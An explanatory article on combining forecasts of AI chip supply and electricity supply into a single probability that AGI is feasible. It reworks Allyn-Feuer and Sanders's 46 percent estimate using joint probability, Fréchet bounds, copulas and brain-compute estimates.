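# Combining chip and power forecasts into one estimate of whether AGI is feasible

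## What does a joint forecast of chips and power for AGI claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that can do most or all of the work people do. Some forecasters try to date its arrival by asking how much computing it would take and when the world could supply that much. A joint forecast of chips and power is one version of this approach. The forecaster estimates the chance that factories will make enough AI chips by a given year and the chance that enough electricity will be available to run them, then combines the two into the chance that both happen. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay written for an Open Philanthropy contest, is the clearest example. It puts the chance of both at 46 percent.

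### What counts as transformative AGI

The contest's organisers had in mind AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI to distinguish it from looser uses of "AGI". They set human cost at $25 an hour, which has to cover running the model, its share of the training cost, and a robot body if the job needs one. They chose a deliberately generous figure, which they estimate is more than 90% of the world's workers earn. They also read the definition as requiring systems to be in large-scale use by the date. A machine as intelligent as a person that writes best-selling books and advises governments would not qualify if it needed a very large amount of computing to run.

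How high this bar is set affects the hardware needed, because most of the running cost comes from the number of copies at work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count about 10 trillion hours of paid human work a year. Doing a tenth of it would take about 250 million human-equivalent machines, each busy half the time. They estimate that, even on chips a hundred times better than those of 2023, these machines would need between 300,000 and 30 million wafers (the silicon discs on which manufacturers print chips) and between 30 and 3,000 gigawatts (GW) of power. One gigawatt is about the output of a large power station.

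A less demanding target is a single machine that matches a person at any price. If it needs 1e20 operations a second (a 1 followed by 20 zeros), that is the low end of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the human brain and at least a hundred times what they allow each worker in their fleet. By their figures for useful output per chip, chips per wafer and power per chip, the machine would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, the leading AI chip of 2023. Those come from some 2,000 wafers and draw about 0.2 GW. This calculation uses the paper's numbers but is not one of its findings. The two targets are far apart, since one large data centre could house the single machine.

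The paper estimates that the workforce would need the equivalent of about a thousand full training runs a year, while a single system needs one. A single system would therefore take less hardware to train, but it could still take a lot. The paper's range for one run goes up to 1e32 operations, which works out to around three billion H100s running for a year.

### From silicon wafer to powered data centre

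The physical chain starts in a fabrication plant, or fab, where machines print circuits onto wafers. AI processors need the most advanced class of chip manufacturing, called leading-edge logic. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of this manufacturing worldwide. Each wafer yields roughly 50 large AI processors.

An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips cut from separate wafers from the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin silicon layer that carries the dense wiring between them, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. In a separate supply-chain analysis, Epoch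 AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

A shortage at any of these steps limits the output of finished chips. The same analysis found that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Memory and packaging therefore limited production that year, while there was logic capacity that AI firms could buy from makers of phones and computers. A forecast that counts only logic wafers, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, uses "enough wafers" as shorthand for enough finished chips, but there can be enough logic wafers while memory runs short.

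Finished chips go into servers. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 processors and can need up to 142 kilowatts. That is about 2 kilowatts per processor. The data centre's cooling and power distribution add to this. In a 2024 study of how far AI training can grow, Epoch AI estimated that an H100, which draws 700 watts by itself, accounts for 1,700 watts at peak once supporting equipment and the building's overhead are included. The last step is supplying the electricity, through a grid connection or on-site generators.

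The number of wafers needed per gigawatt links a chip forecast to a power forecast. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, said in a March 2026 interview that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory.

Working computing capacity is then the smaller of the number of chips on hand and the number that the available power can run. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips. With one gigawatt, an owner of 600,000 chips has 100,000 idle, and an owner of 400,000 chips leaves a fifth of the power unused. Adding more of the plentiful input does not increase computing capacity. Engineers call the scarcer input the binding constraint.

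Both kinds of mismatch have happened, though the evidence is much better for chips without power than for power without chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings with power, according to TechRadar. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026), which is about processors that a company has bought but cannot switch on, describes the same problem at Amazon. Internal emails obtained by Business Insider showed about $5 billion of Nvidia racks due in August 2026 and some equipment waiting in warehouses for electricity. Amazon defended the practice, and IBTimes UK cautions that the emails do not establish that all the incoming racks are idle. The evidence for power without chips is a claim by one analyst, Patel, that Google could not get enough of its own chips made to fill its data centres. Google bought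 Nvidia chips to fill them, so the power was still used.

### Two supplies and an unknown need

A joint forecast concerns two events: the world makes enough wafers for AGI by a stated date, and enough electricity is available for AGI by that date. In such a forecast, AGI is "feasible" if both events occur. Each event depends on whether supply meets need.

The two comparisons cover different periods. Chips accumulate over their lifetime, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume is five years, so a need for 10 million wafers means making 2 million a year for five years. A data centre that needs a gigawatt needs it continuously and can't use electricity generated last year.

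The supply of chips and power is easier to study than the amount AGI will need, because companies publish construction plans and analysts can count machines, but nobody has built AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the human brain as their best reference point, and give only an 80 percent chance that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing and ten thousand times as much. They estimate that training alone would take between 20,000 and 1 billion wafers of the improved chips of 2038.

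They estimate that the world produced about 2 million 5-nanometre wafers in 2022. At that rate, if every wafer went to AI, meeting a need for 100,000 wafers would take less than three weeks, and meeting a need for 1 billion would take 500 years. The first target is almost certain to be within reach by 2043 and the second is very unlikely to be, regardless of how quickly fabs are built.

The probability of "enough wafers" therefore reflects uncertainty about both how many wafers industry will make and how many AGI will require. A figure near 50 percent can arise because about half of the plausible requirements are easy to meet and the other half are out of reach, rather than because the world has an even chance of meeting a known requirement. The probability can also change a lot without any change in chip production. For example, a discovery that AGI needs little computing would raise the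 probabilities of enough wafers and enough power at the same time.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Combining the two events requires some probability theory. Suppose a host invites Ann and Ben to dinner every week, and each comes half the time. That 50 percent is each guest's *marginal probability*, the chance of one event taken alone. The *joint probability* is the chance that both events happen, in this case that both guests come to the same dinner. The two marginals are not enough to determine it.

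It depends on how Ann's evenings are connected with Ben's. Ann and Ben may be strangers who each decide alone, a couple who go everywhere together, or parents of a small child who take turns going out because they have no babysitter. Over 100 evenings the host would see the following.

| Ann and Ben are | Both come | Only Ann | Only Ben | Neither | Chance that Ben comes, given that Ann does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
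| strangers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| a couple who go everywhere together | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| parents taking turns at home | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

In every row, Ann and Ben each come on 50 evenings. The last column gives the *conditional probability*, the chance of one event given that another has happened. The joint probability, the chance that both happen, equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. For the couple, that is 50 percent times 100 percent, or 50 percent.

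The strangers' arrivals are *independent*, so learning that Ann has arrived leaves Ben's chance at 50 percent. The host can multiply the two marginals to get the joint probability, 25 percent, only when the arrivals are independent. Otherwise it can be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, limits that statisticians call the Fréchet bounds. Events can be dependent without one causing the other. The couple, for example, arrive together because they made a single decision.

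By the same rule, the chance that chips and power both suffice is the chance of enough wafers times the chance of enough power if there are enough wafers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders build their whole forecast this way, multiplying the probabilities of a series of necessary steps, each conditional on the steps before it. A forecaster who instead multiplies the two marginal probabilities is making a factual claim, perhaps without noticing, that learning there will be enough wafers would give no reason to change the estimate for power.

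### Feasible, planned and likely to be built

Forecasts of chip and power supply also differ in what they count as supply. Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that a training run of 2e29 operations, about ten thousand times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be technically feasible by 2030. It largely set aside whether any company would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars involved. Epoch AI argued that, with three to five years' notice, a buyer prepared to finance new power stations could get far more electricity than current projections allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, takes a similar position on chips. It concludes that production limits are unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030 if investment continues, but that it is unknown whether investment will continue.

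Plans are currently a poor guide to how much capacity exists. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, cites a finding by the market-intelligence firm Currence that builders had yet to break ground on half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026. His example is SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer that lists 8.8 GW of contracted projects but has only a fraction of that under construction and operates no data centre yet. Goldman Sachs, as quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, estimates that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. Currence counts late starts and Goldman Sachs predicts how much will be built, but both figures imply that a forecaster who entered announced gigawatts as supply would overstate it. Plans can also understate what is possible, because chip makers will not order tools for demand they do not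 foresee. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore call the industry's planning forecasts self-fulfilling.

Their own estimate, 46 percent, is the probability that companies will actually build enough chip and power capacity, given investors' doubts. It assumes a world that has already found the algorithms for AGI, cut the cost of running it below $25 an hour and produced cheap, capable robots. They expect companies in such a world to build fabs and power stations far faster than today, and they say their probability would be substantially lower without this assumption. The estimate is therefore higher than the odds they would give for the world as it stood in 2023, and it cannot be compared directly with a forecast that extends current construction.

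## How should two linked probabilities be combined?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 51 percent chance of enough wafers and a 57 percent chance of enough power. Multiplying these gives 29 percent, but their joint estimate is 46 percent. The 17-point difference comes entirely from how they treat the connection between the two events. The paper includes its table of guesses, so readers can rework the estimate under other assumptions. The reworked figures here are calculated from that table and do not appear in the paper.

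### What 51 and 57 percent allow

If A is the event that there are enough wafers and B is the event that there is enough power, the joint probability is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The marginal probabilities, P(A) and P(B), give only the first factor, 51 percent, but they still limit the joint probability.

If 51 of 100 equally likely futures have enough wafers and 57 have enough power, at least 8 must have both, because 51 and 57 add up to 108. At most 51 can have both, because only 51 have enough wafers. The joint probability therefore lies between 8 and 51 percent. In general, the upper limit is the smaller of the two marginals, and the lower limit is their sum minus 100 percent, or zero if that is negative. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. Nataf's *Détermination des distributions de probabilités dont les marges sont données*, a note that Maurice Fréchet presented, credits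 him with both limits and with the proof that infinitely many joint distributions share the same pair of marginals.

Each joint probability in that range implies a value for P(B given A). The plain product, 29 percent, implies 57 percent, the same as P(B), while the paper's 46 percent implies 90 percent. The bottom of the range implies 15 percent, and the top implies 100 percent.

### Why the paper's table gives 46 percent

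Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine the wafer and power forecasts without estimating P(B given A) directly. They list seven possible amounts of computing AGI might need, each roughly ten times the one before, and give each a one-in-seven chance. For each amount, they guess the chance of making enough wafers and the chance of building enough power, and multiply the two. They then average the seven products.

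| Wafers needed | Power needed (GW) | Enough wafers | Enough power | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 100,000 | under 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| over 1 billion | over 10,000 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| **Average** | | **51%** | **57%** | **46%** |

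As a formula, the joint probability is a sum over the need levels:

P(A and B) = sum of P(level) × P(A given level) × P(B given level)

= 1/7 × (0.980 + 0.980 + 0.855 + 0.335 + 0.033 + 0.003 + 0.000) = 0.455.

The calculation first fixes the need, then multiplies the plain probabilities, as it would for independent events. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, which means that two events are independent once a third fact is known, even if they are strongly dependent before then.

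Suppose it snows on half of all evenings, and that Ann and Ben, the dinner guests who are strangers to each other, each have a 90 percent chance of coming when the roads are clear and a 10 percent chance when it snows. Neither knows what the other is doing. Each still comes half the time, and multiplying those chances would suggest that both come on 25 percent of evenings. In fact, both come on 81 percent of clear evenings and 1 percent of snowy ones, which averages to 41 percent. Ann's arrival has no effect on Ben's, but a host who hasn't seen the weather can infer from it that the roads are probably clear and that Ben is therefore more likely to come.

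How much AGI needs has the same role in the forecast as the weather has in the dinner example. Learning that the world has enough wafers is evidence that AGI does not need very many, in which case it probably does not need much power either. Sorting 100 futures the same way as the dinners shows how much this changes the combined estimate.

| | Both | Wafers only | Power only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
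| Paper's table | 46 | 5 | 11 | 38 |
| Plain product of 51% and 57% | 29 | 22 | 28 | 21 |

The paper's guesses imply an 84% chance that wafers and power succeed or fail together, and so a 16% chance of having one without the other. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would put the second figure at 50%. The choice of method therefore also affects how often a forecaster should expect idle chips or spare power.

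The strength of the link can also be expressed as a correlation. For two yes/no events, this is usually the joint probability minus the product of the two separate probabilities, divided by the square root of P(A) × P(not A) × P(B) × P(not B). Here the difference is 0.455 − 0.289 = 0.166 and the square root is 0.248, so the correlation is about 0.67. The highest possible value is 0.88, not 1, because the two events have different marginal probabilities, so one must sometimes happen without the other.

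The gap is the average of the seven products minus the product of the two averages, which is the covariance between the wafer and power columns. Both columns fall from near certainty in the top row to almost zero in the bottom row. If either column had the same figure in every row, the gap would be zero and multiplying 51 by 57 would be correct.

### Other assumptions about dependence

The paper's table rests on two assumptions about dependence. One is that the levels of chip and power need line up, so that a world needing 10 million wafers also needs 100 GW. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that chips' computing efficiency and energy efficiency could improve at different rates, which would weaken the link between the two needs. They treat the needs as "jointly linked" to keep the analysis simple, since they expect the two to be more correlated than not. If the levels were independent, the joint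 probability would fall to the product of the two probabilities, 29 percent. If the levels lined up in half of all futures and were unrelated in the other half, it would be 37 percent.

The paper also assumes that wafer and power supplies are independent within each row, so at a given level of need, having enough wafers doesn't make having enough power any more likely. This may not hold, since an investment boom or a war could change both supplies whatever the need turned out to be. The Fréchet bounds, which apply to each row separately, show how much this could matter. If AGI needs 10 million wafers, the chance of having enough wafers is 50 percent and the chance of having enough power is 67 percent, so the chance of having both lies between 17 and 50 percent. The paper multiplies the two and gets 34 percent.

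The average is 43 percent with every row set to its lower bound and 51 percent with every row set to its upper bound. The answer would therefore move from 46 percent only to somewhere in that range, even if wafers and power were as strongly opposed or as closely tied as the odds in each row permit.

The range is narrow because, in most rows, dependence between the two inputs can barely change the chance of having both. If AGI needs 100,000 wafers, each input is 99 percent likely, so the chance of both is at least 98 percent. If it needs a billion, neither input is likely, and the chance of both is at most 5 percent. More than half of the eight-point range comes from the row for 10 million wafers, where the outcome is in doubt.

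| Assumption | Chance of both |
|---|---|
| As opposed as the marginals allow | 8% |
| Independent | 29% |
| Needs line up in half of futures, independent within each row | 37% |
| Needs line up, supplies as opposed as each row allows | 43% |
| Needs line up, independent within each row (the paper) | 46% |
| Needs line up, supplies as closely tied as each row allows | 51% |

The assumption that the needs line up therefore deserves the closest examination. Removing it can lower the estimate by 17 points, whereas dependence within the rows can lower it by at most 3 or raise it by at most 5. These figures all depend on the one-in-seven weights, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe as a flat guess over five orders of magnitude with two tails.

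### When the need is better known

Suppose researchers learned that AGI will take either 1 million or 10 million wafers, with equal odds, and a matching amount of power. Only two rows of the table would remain. The marginal probabilities would rise to 70 percent for wafers and 81 percent for power, which multiply to 57 percent. The joint probability would be the average of 85.5 and 33.5, or 60 percent.

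The gap between the two methods has shrunk from 17 points to 3, and the correlation from 0.67 to 0.16. The need is now uncertain by only a factor of ten, so we learn much less about its size from finding that there are enough wafers. If researchers knew the need exactly, only one row would remain and, under the paper's assumption, simply multiplying the two probabilities would be right.

Dependence still matters when the need is known. The bounds within the two remaining rows give a joint probability anywhere from 51 to 70 percent, a range of 19 points compared with 8 for the full table. The range is wider because the rows where dependence could not change the joint probability have dropped out, and the doubtful row now carries half the weight. So as estimates of the compute requirement improve, a forecaster can worry less about the shared need but has to worry more about events that help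 or hurt both supplies.

### The smaller of two supplies

Seven rows are a coarse way to describe a quantity that could take any value. A continuous version uses three amounts of computing. C is the amount the available chips could deliver, P is the amount the available power could run, and R is the amount AGI requires. The scarcer input limits the usable computing, so AGI is feasible if the smaller of C and P is at least R.

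It helps to work with logarithms, so that each unit is a factor of ten. The surplus of chips is then C − R and the surplus of power is P − R, and both have to be zero or more. Suppose C, P and R vary independently, each following a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The two surpluses are still correlated, because the same R is subtracted from both. Their covariance is the variance of R, and the correlation is

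Var(R) / √((Var C + Var R) × (Var P + Var R)).

The correlation is zero if R is known exactly, because R then has no variance, and it approaches 1 if uncertainty about R is much larger than uncertainty about the supplies.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 orders of magnitude for each supply and 2 for the requirement. That gives about a two-in-three chance that each supply lands within a factor of three of its central forecast, and that the requirement lands within a factor of a hundred. The chip and power margins over the requirement then have a correlation of 4/4.25, or 0.94. If each supply alone has an even chance of being enough, the exact formula for the joint probability, 1/4 + arcsin(correlation)/(2π), gives 44.5 percent. Multiplying the two even chances would give 25 percent.

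If the requirement also has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the joint probability to 33 percent. The joint probability can be found without a formula, because C, P and R now have the same distribution and each has a one in three chance of being the smallest. AGI is feasible only when R is the smallest. The same argument would work for any distribution that all three shared.

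The two supplies may also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the need, and the next table adds that possibility. Each supply still has a standard deviation of 0.5 and even odds, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 25 percent throughout.

| Standard deviation of the requirement | Supplies correlated at −0.5 | Supplies independent | Supplies correlated at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known exactly) | 17% | 25% | 33% |
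| 0.5 | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 43% |
| 2 | 43% | 45% | 46% |

In the bottom row, as in the paper's full table, the requirement is uncertain by factors of a hundred, and the correlation between the supplies hardly changes the joint probability. The correlation matters most in the top row, where it raises the joint probability from 17 to 33 percent.

The similarity with the paper extends to the numbers. Seven equally likely levels a factor of ten apart have a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, if each open-ended level counts as one more step. The wafer odds fall from 90 to 10 percent over two steps, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 for wafer supply, and the power odds imply about 0.9. With these values and marginals of 51 and 57 percent, the continuous version gives a joint probability of about 45 percent. Dividing the range into seven rows therefore has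 little effect on the result.

Suppose C and P are independent and have equal central forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The central forecast for usable computing, which is the median of the smaller supply, is then only about 53 percent of that shared figure, because either supply could fall short. If chips and power each have a central forecast of 100 million processors' worth of computing, the central forecast for what can actually run is about 53 million. When comparing published forecasts, it is easy to miss this and use the 100 million figure. The reduction is smaller when the two supplies move together more closely.

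### A shock that hits both supplies

An event that changes the chances of both inputs being sufficient is a common cause, and it can be modelled in the same way as the need level. In an invented example, chips and power each have an independent 80 percent chance of being enough if the event doesn't happen. The event has a 20 percent chance of happening, and it would cut the chance for chips to 10 percent and the chance for power to 50 percent.

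| | Chance | Enough chips | Enough power | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Shock | 20% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Overall | | 66% | 74% | 52% |

The overall marginals, 66 and 74 percent, multiply to 49 percent, so the dependence that the shock creates adds 3 points to the joint probability. This gap equals the chance of the shock, times the chance of no shock, times the drop in the chip probability, times the drop in the power probability, which here is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.034. The gap is large only if the shock is neither rare nor nearly certain and hurts both inputs badly. A shock that ruins chip supply but leaves power alone creates no dependence, because the drop in the power probability is zero.

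The formula also covers an event that hurts one input and helps the other. If the shock raised the probability for power from 80 to 95 percent, perhaps because idle factories and unfinished data centres left more electricity for everyone else, the marginals would be 66 percent for chips and 83 percent for power. Their product is 55 percent, but the joint probability is 53 percent.

Positive dependence lifts the joint probability above the product of the marginals, but the shock that produced the dependence also lowered the joint probability from 64 percent to 52. A forecaster who leaves out the shock overestimates the joint probability by 12 points, while one who includes it in both marginals and then multiplies them underestimates it by only 3. For a shock of this kind, getting the marginals right matters more than getting the dependence right.

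Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give war, pandemic and economic depression their own steps later in their chain of conditional probabilities. Lowering the odds in the rows of their table to allow for a war, while leaving the later step unchanged, would therefore count the risk of war twice.

### Copulas and the extremes

The shared need and the shock each explain why two supplies go together. A copula is a general way to describe dependence without explaining its cause. A forecaster with a full range of possible values for chip output and another for power can convert each outcome to a percentile of its own range. A year at the 90th percentile for chips, for example, has higher output than 90 percent of the forecast outcomes. The copula is the joint distribution of the two percentiles. It describes how good years for chips go with good years for power, but not how many chips or gigawatts to expect.

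Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution can be written as a copula applied to its marginals, and that only one copula fits if the marginals are continuous (restated in Clemen and Reilly, 1999, *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*). An analyst can therefore settle each marginal first and add the dependence afterwards. Clemen and Reilly recommend the normal copula, which can join marginals of any shape and links their percentiles as they would be linked in a pair of correlated bell curves.

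For yes/no events, the copula is not unique. *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) explains that a discrete joint distribution fixes the copula only on a grid of points, so many different copulas can fit the same distribution. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), a paper about deliberately deleting data, works out the grid for zero-one variables. With two such variables, once the marginals are set, only the copula's value at one grid point is left to determine. For the 46 percent estimate, that value is the 38 percent chance that wafers and power both fall short. Every copula with that value at that point gives the same joint probability.

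Two yes/no events need only one number beyond their individual probabilities, so choosing a whole copula for them adds nothing. *Bernoulli amputation* shows that a simple mixture can reproduce any positively linked case. In the mixture, the two events are as closely tied as their marginals allow in some share of futures and independent in the rest. The paper's joint probability of 46 percent corresponds to a share of 76 percent, which puts it about three quarters of the way from the product of the two probabilities to the upper bound.

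The correlation of 0.67 between the events, together with the probability of each, determines the probability that both happen. But a correlation between the quantities behind the events, such as an analyst's statement that chip output and power supply are correlated at 0.5, does not determine how likely both are to be enough.

Two copulas can have the same rank correlation, the correlation between percentiles, but give different joint probabilities. For example, suppose a normal copula and a mixture both have a rank correlation of 0.5. In the mixture, chips and power land on exactly the same percentile in half of all futures and are unrelated in the other half. If each supply has a 50 percent chance of being enough, the probability that both are enough is 34 percent with the normal copula and 37.5 percent with the mixture.

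The disagreement is much greater in the extremes, for example over the chance that power has one of its worst outcomes given that chips have one of theirs.

| Outcome | Independent | Normal copula | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5 percent | 5% | 25% | 52% |
| Worst 1 percent | 1% | 14% | 50% |

With the normal copula, the link weakens as the outcomes become more extreme and disappears in the limit, while with the mixture it stays near one half however bad the outcome. The two models would be hard to tell apart using data from ordinary years, but their forecasts of a simultaneous collapse would differ by a factor of more than three. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2010), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, describe linear correlation as a natural measure for normally distributed risks and the wider family of elliptical ones, and argue that risk managers need an understanding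 of dependence that goes beyond it. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, also concluded that the method used to impose correlation on randomly drawn inputs can substantially change a simulation's results.

The link between the two supplies affects the 46 percent estimate more when both are unusually high than when both are unusually low, because a very large need can be met only if both do exceptionally well. The paper gives a 10 percent chance of reaching 100 million wafers and a 33 percent chance of reaching 1,000 GW. The chance of reaching both is 3 percent if the two are independent, about 7 percent under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, and at most 10 percent. Even that upper bound would add only 1 point to the overall estimate, since the row has a weight of one seventh. But for a forecaster who is convinced that AGI will need that much,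 the whole estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, depending on how the two supplies are linked at the extremes.

### Asking experts about dependence

There are no past AGI build-outs from which to measure a correlation, so the number has to come from judgment. Clemen and Reilly tested how well people make such judgments by asking 58 business students about three pairs of monthly share returns, whose true correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. The students answered in three ways. First, they estimated the correlation directly. Second, they gave the chance that, of two months picked at random, the one with the higher return on one share also had the higher return on the other. Third, they estimated the percentile of one return given the percentile of the other.

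The three methods each had an average error of about 0.25. The students could tell strong links from weak ones but understated the strong ones, putting the correlation of 0.95 at about 0.8. It was a small pilot study, and most of the students had little or no experience in finance. If forecasters of chips and power misjudged the correlation of 0.67 by the same amount, they would put the joint probability anywhere from 39 percent to its ceiling of 51 percent. The comparison is loose because the students were judging continuous returns.

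Errors like these do not always matter. In an example about an airline buying an aircraft, Clemen and Reilly found that simulations with independent and correlated inputs gave almost the same expected profit, about $12,400. The independent version overstated the spread of outcomes, with a standard deviation of $23,600 instead of $20,200. When they moved the correlations up or down by 0.25, half of the resulting expected profits stayed within 7 percent of the original. Dependence matters more for a joint feasibility estimate because it directly changes the probability that both conditions hold at once.

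Clemen and Reilly also think that asking an expert for a correlation is sometimes the wrong approach. The question about pairs of months makes sense because there are many months, but it is hard to answer for an event that happens once. For variables with few possible outcomes, they suggest that asking for conditional probabilities may be much easier, especially when the expert understands what causes what. In their example, an engineer judges the chance that a nuclear reactor's containment vessel fails given which subsystems have already failed.

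Chips and power for AGI fit that description, since each has two outcomes, the event happens once, and the main cause of the dependence is known. The paper's table already gives the odds conditional on the need. To drop its assumption of independence within the rows, a forecaster would have to add one estimate to each row, the probability of enough power given both that need and that the world has made the wafers. At 10 million wafers, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in effect put this at 67 percent, the same as without the wafers. An expert who put it at 80 percent would raise the chance of both in that row from 34 to 40 percent, and the overall estimate by about 1 percentage point.

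## Why do the need for wafers and the need for power rise together?

The needs for wafers and power rise together because every chip that does AGI's calculations also draws electricity. How closely they do so depends on the compute requirement and the number of wafers needed to fill a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Estimates of the compute requirement differ by a factor of a million or more, while estimates of wafers per gigawatt differ by a factor of about ten.

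### Estimates from the human brain

Estimates of the computation AGI needs usually start from the brain, the only system known to do everything AGI is supposed to do. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a simple estimate in a 2020 draft report. The brain has about 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If a signal counts as one operation, the brain does 1e15 operations a second, which Cotra raised to 1e16 in several calculations to leave a margin. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith compared four methods, based on how neurons work, the tasks that brain regions perform, the energy the brain uses and the traffic between its cells. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give his range as 1e15 to 1e21.

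Their own figure, 1e20 to 1e21, is about five orders of magnitude above Cotra's because they make two corrections. The first multiplies Cotra's figure by 1,000 because a real neuron does more than an artificial one. They cite an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the signals of a single brain cell. The second multiplies by another 100 because a neuron keeps computing whether to fire even while it stays silent, and it could fire about 100 times a second.

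Both corrections assume that a machine has to match the brain's machinery. But reproducing every signal of a cell may take far more work than doing the cell's job, just as simulating the circuits of a pocket calculator takes far more work than adding two numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this by using a wide range of computing needs in their forecast. They assume an H100 does 1e15 useful operations a second. At that rate, one H100 matches Cotra's lower estimate of the brain, while by their own estimate it would take 100,000 to a million H100s.

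Training adds a separate need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a machine learning at brain speed from thirty years of experience would use about 1e30 operations. That is 2,000 times the 5e26 used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in an Epoch AI summary with data to late 2025. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach 1e30 in about five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also scaled up an estimate by the chip maker Cerebras and got nearly 1e35. Reaching that would take about twelve years at the same pace, unless better algorithms reduced the need.

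### Evidence from working agents

Forecasters can now also look at how much computing useful AI systems consume. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of an Epoch AI report, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. Because memory limits chip production, they started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), calculated how many Nvidia GB300 processors that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each processor can run.

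An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week. With today's best models, there would be about 33 million to 167 million agents, working as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, there would be about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

The computing each agent uses can be worked out from the world's stock of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put that stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. If it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, its pace in the year to mid-2026, it will reach about 100 million by the end of 2027. One agent using a top model would then take between 0.6 and 3 H100s, and one using the cheaper model about a twentieth of an H100.

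People who rely on agents for their work use much more than this, partly because they run several at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, said he had seen AI companies pay up to $2.40 an hour for an H100. At that price, $2,400 buys 1,000 hours of H100 time, or about 40 chips running day and night. The true number of chips is probably lower, because list prices include the seller's margin.

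| Estimate | Operations a second | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, Cotra | 1e15 to 1e16 | 1 to 10 |
| Brain, Carlsmith | 1e15 to 1e21 | 1 to 1 million |
| Brain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1e20 to 1e21 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| One worker in their AGI workforce | 6e15 to 6e17 | 6 to 600 |
| One agent, cheaper model | 5e13 | 0.05 |
| One agent, best models | 6e14 to 3e15 | 0.6 to 3 |
| All agents of a median OpenAI researcher | up to 4e16 | up to 40 |

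The fourth row is a range of 300,000 to 30 million wafers divided by 250 million machines, both figures from the paper, and it assumes chips a hundred times better than the H100. The rows for agents are rough because they combine a projection with an assumed growth rate or a price.

These figures can be converted back into wafers. The paper's target, a tenth of the world's paid work, is about a trillion hours a year. On the paper's improved chips, agents like today's best could work that many hours with 14,000 to 70,000 wafers. If each eight-hour day of work took as much computing as the median OpenAI researcher buys, they would need about 3 million wafers. The lowest four of the paper's seven levels of need cover this whole range. Giving those four levels equal odds, and the others none, would raise the joint estimate from 46 to 79 percent.

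That would be justified only if agents could gain the many abilities they still lack without using more computing. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. It is also much easier for an agent to run for as many hours as a person works than to do the same work, and none of these agents has a robot body.

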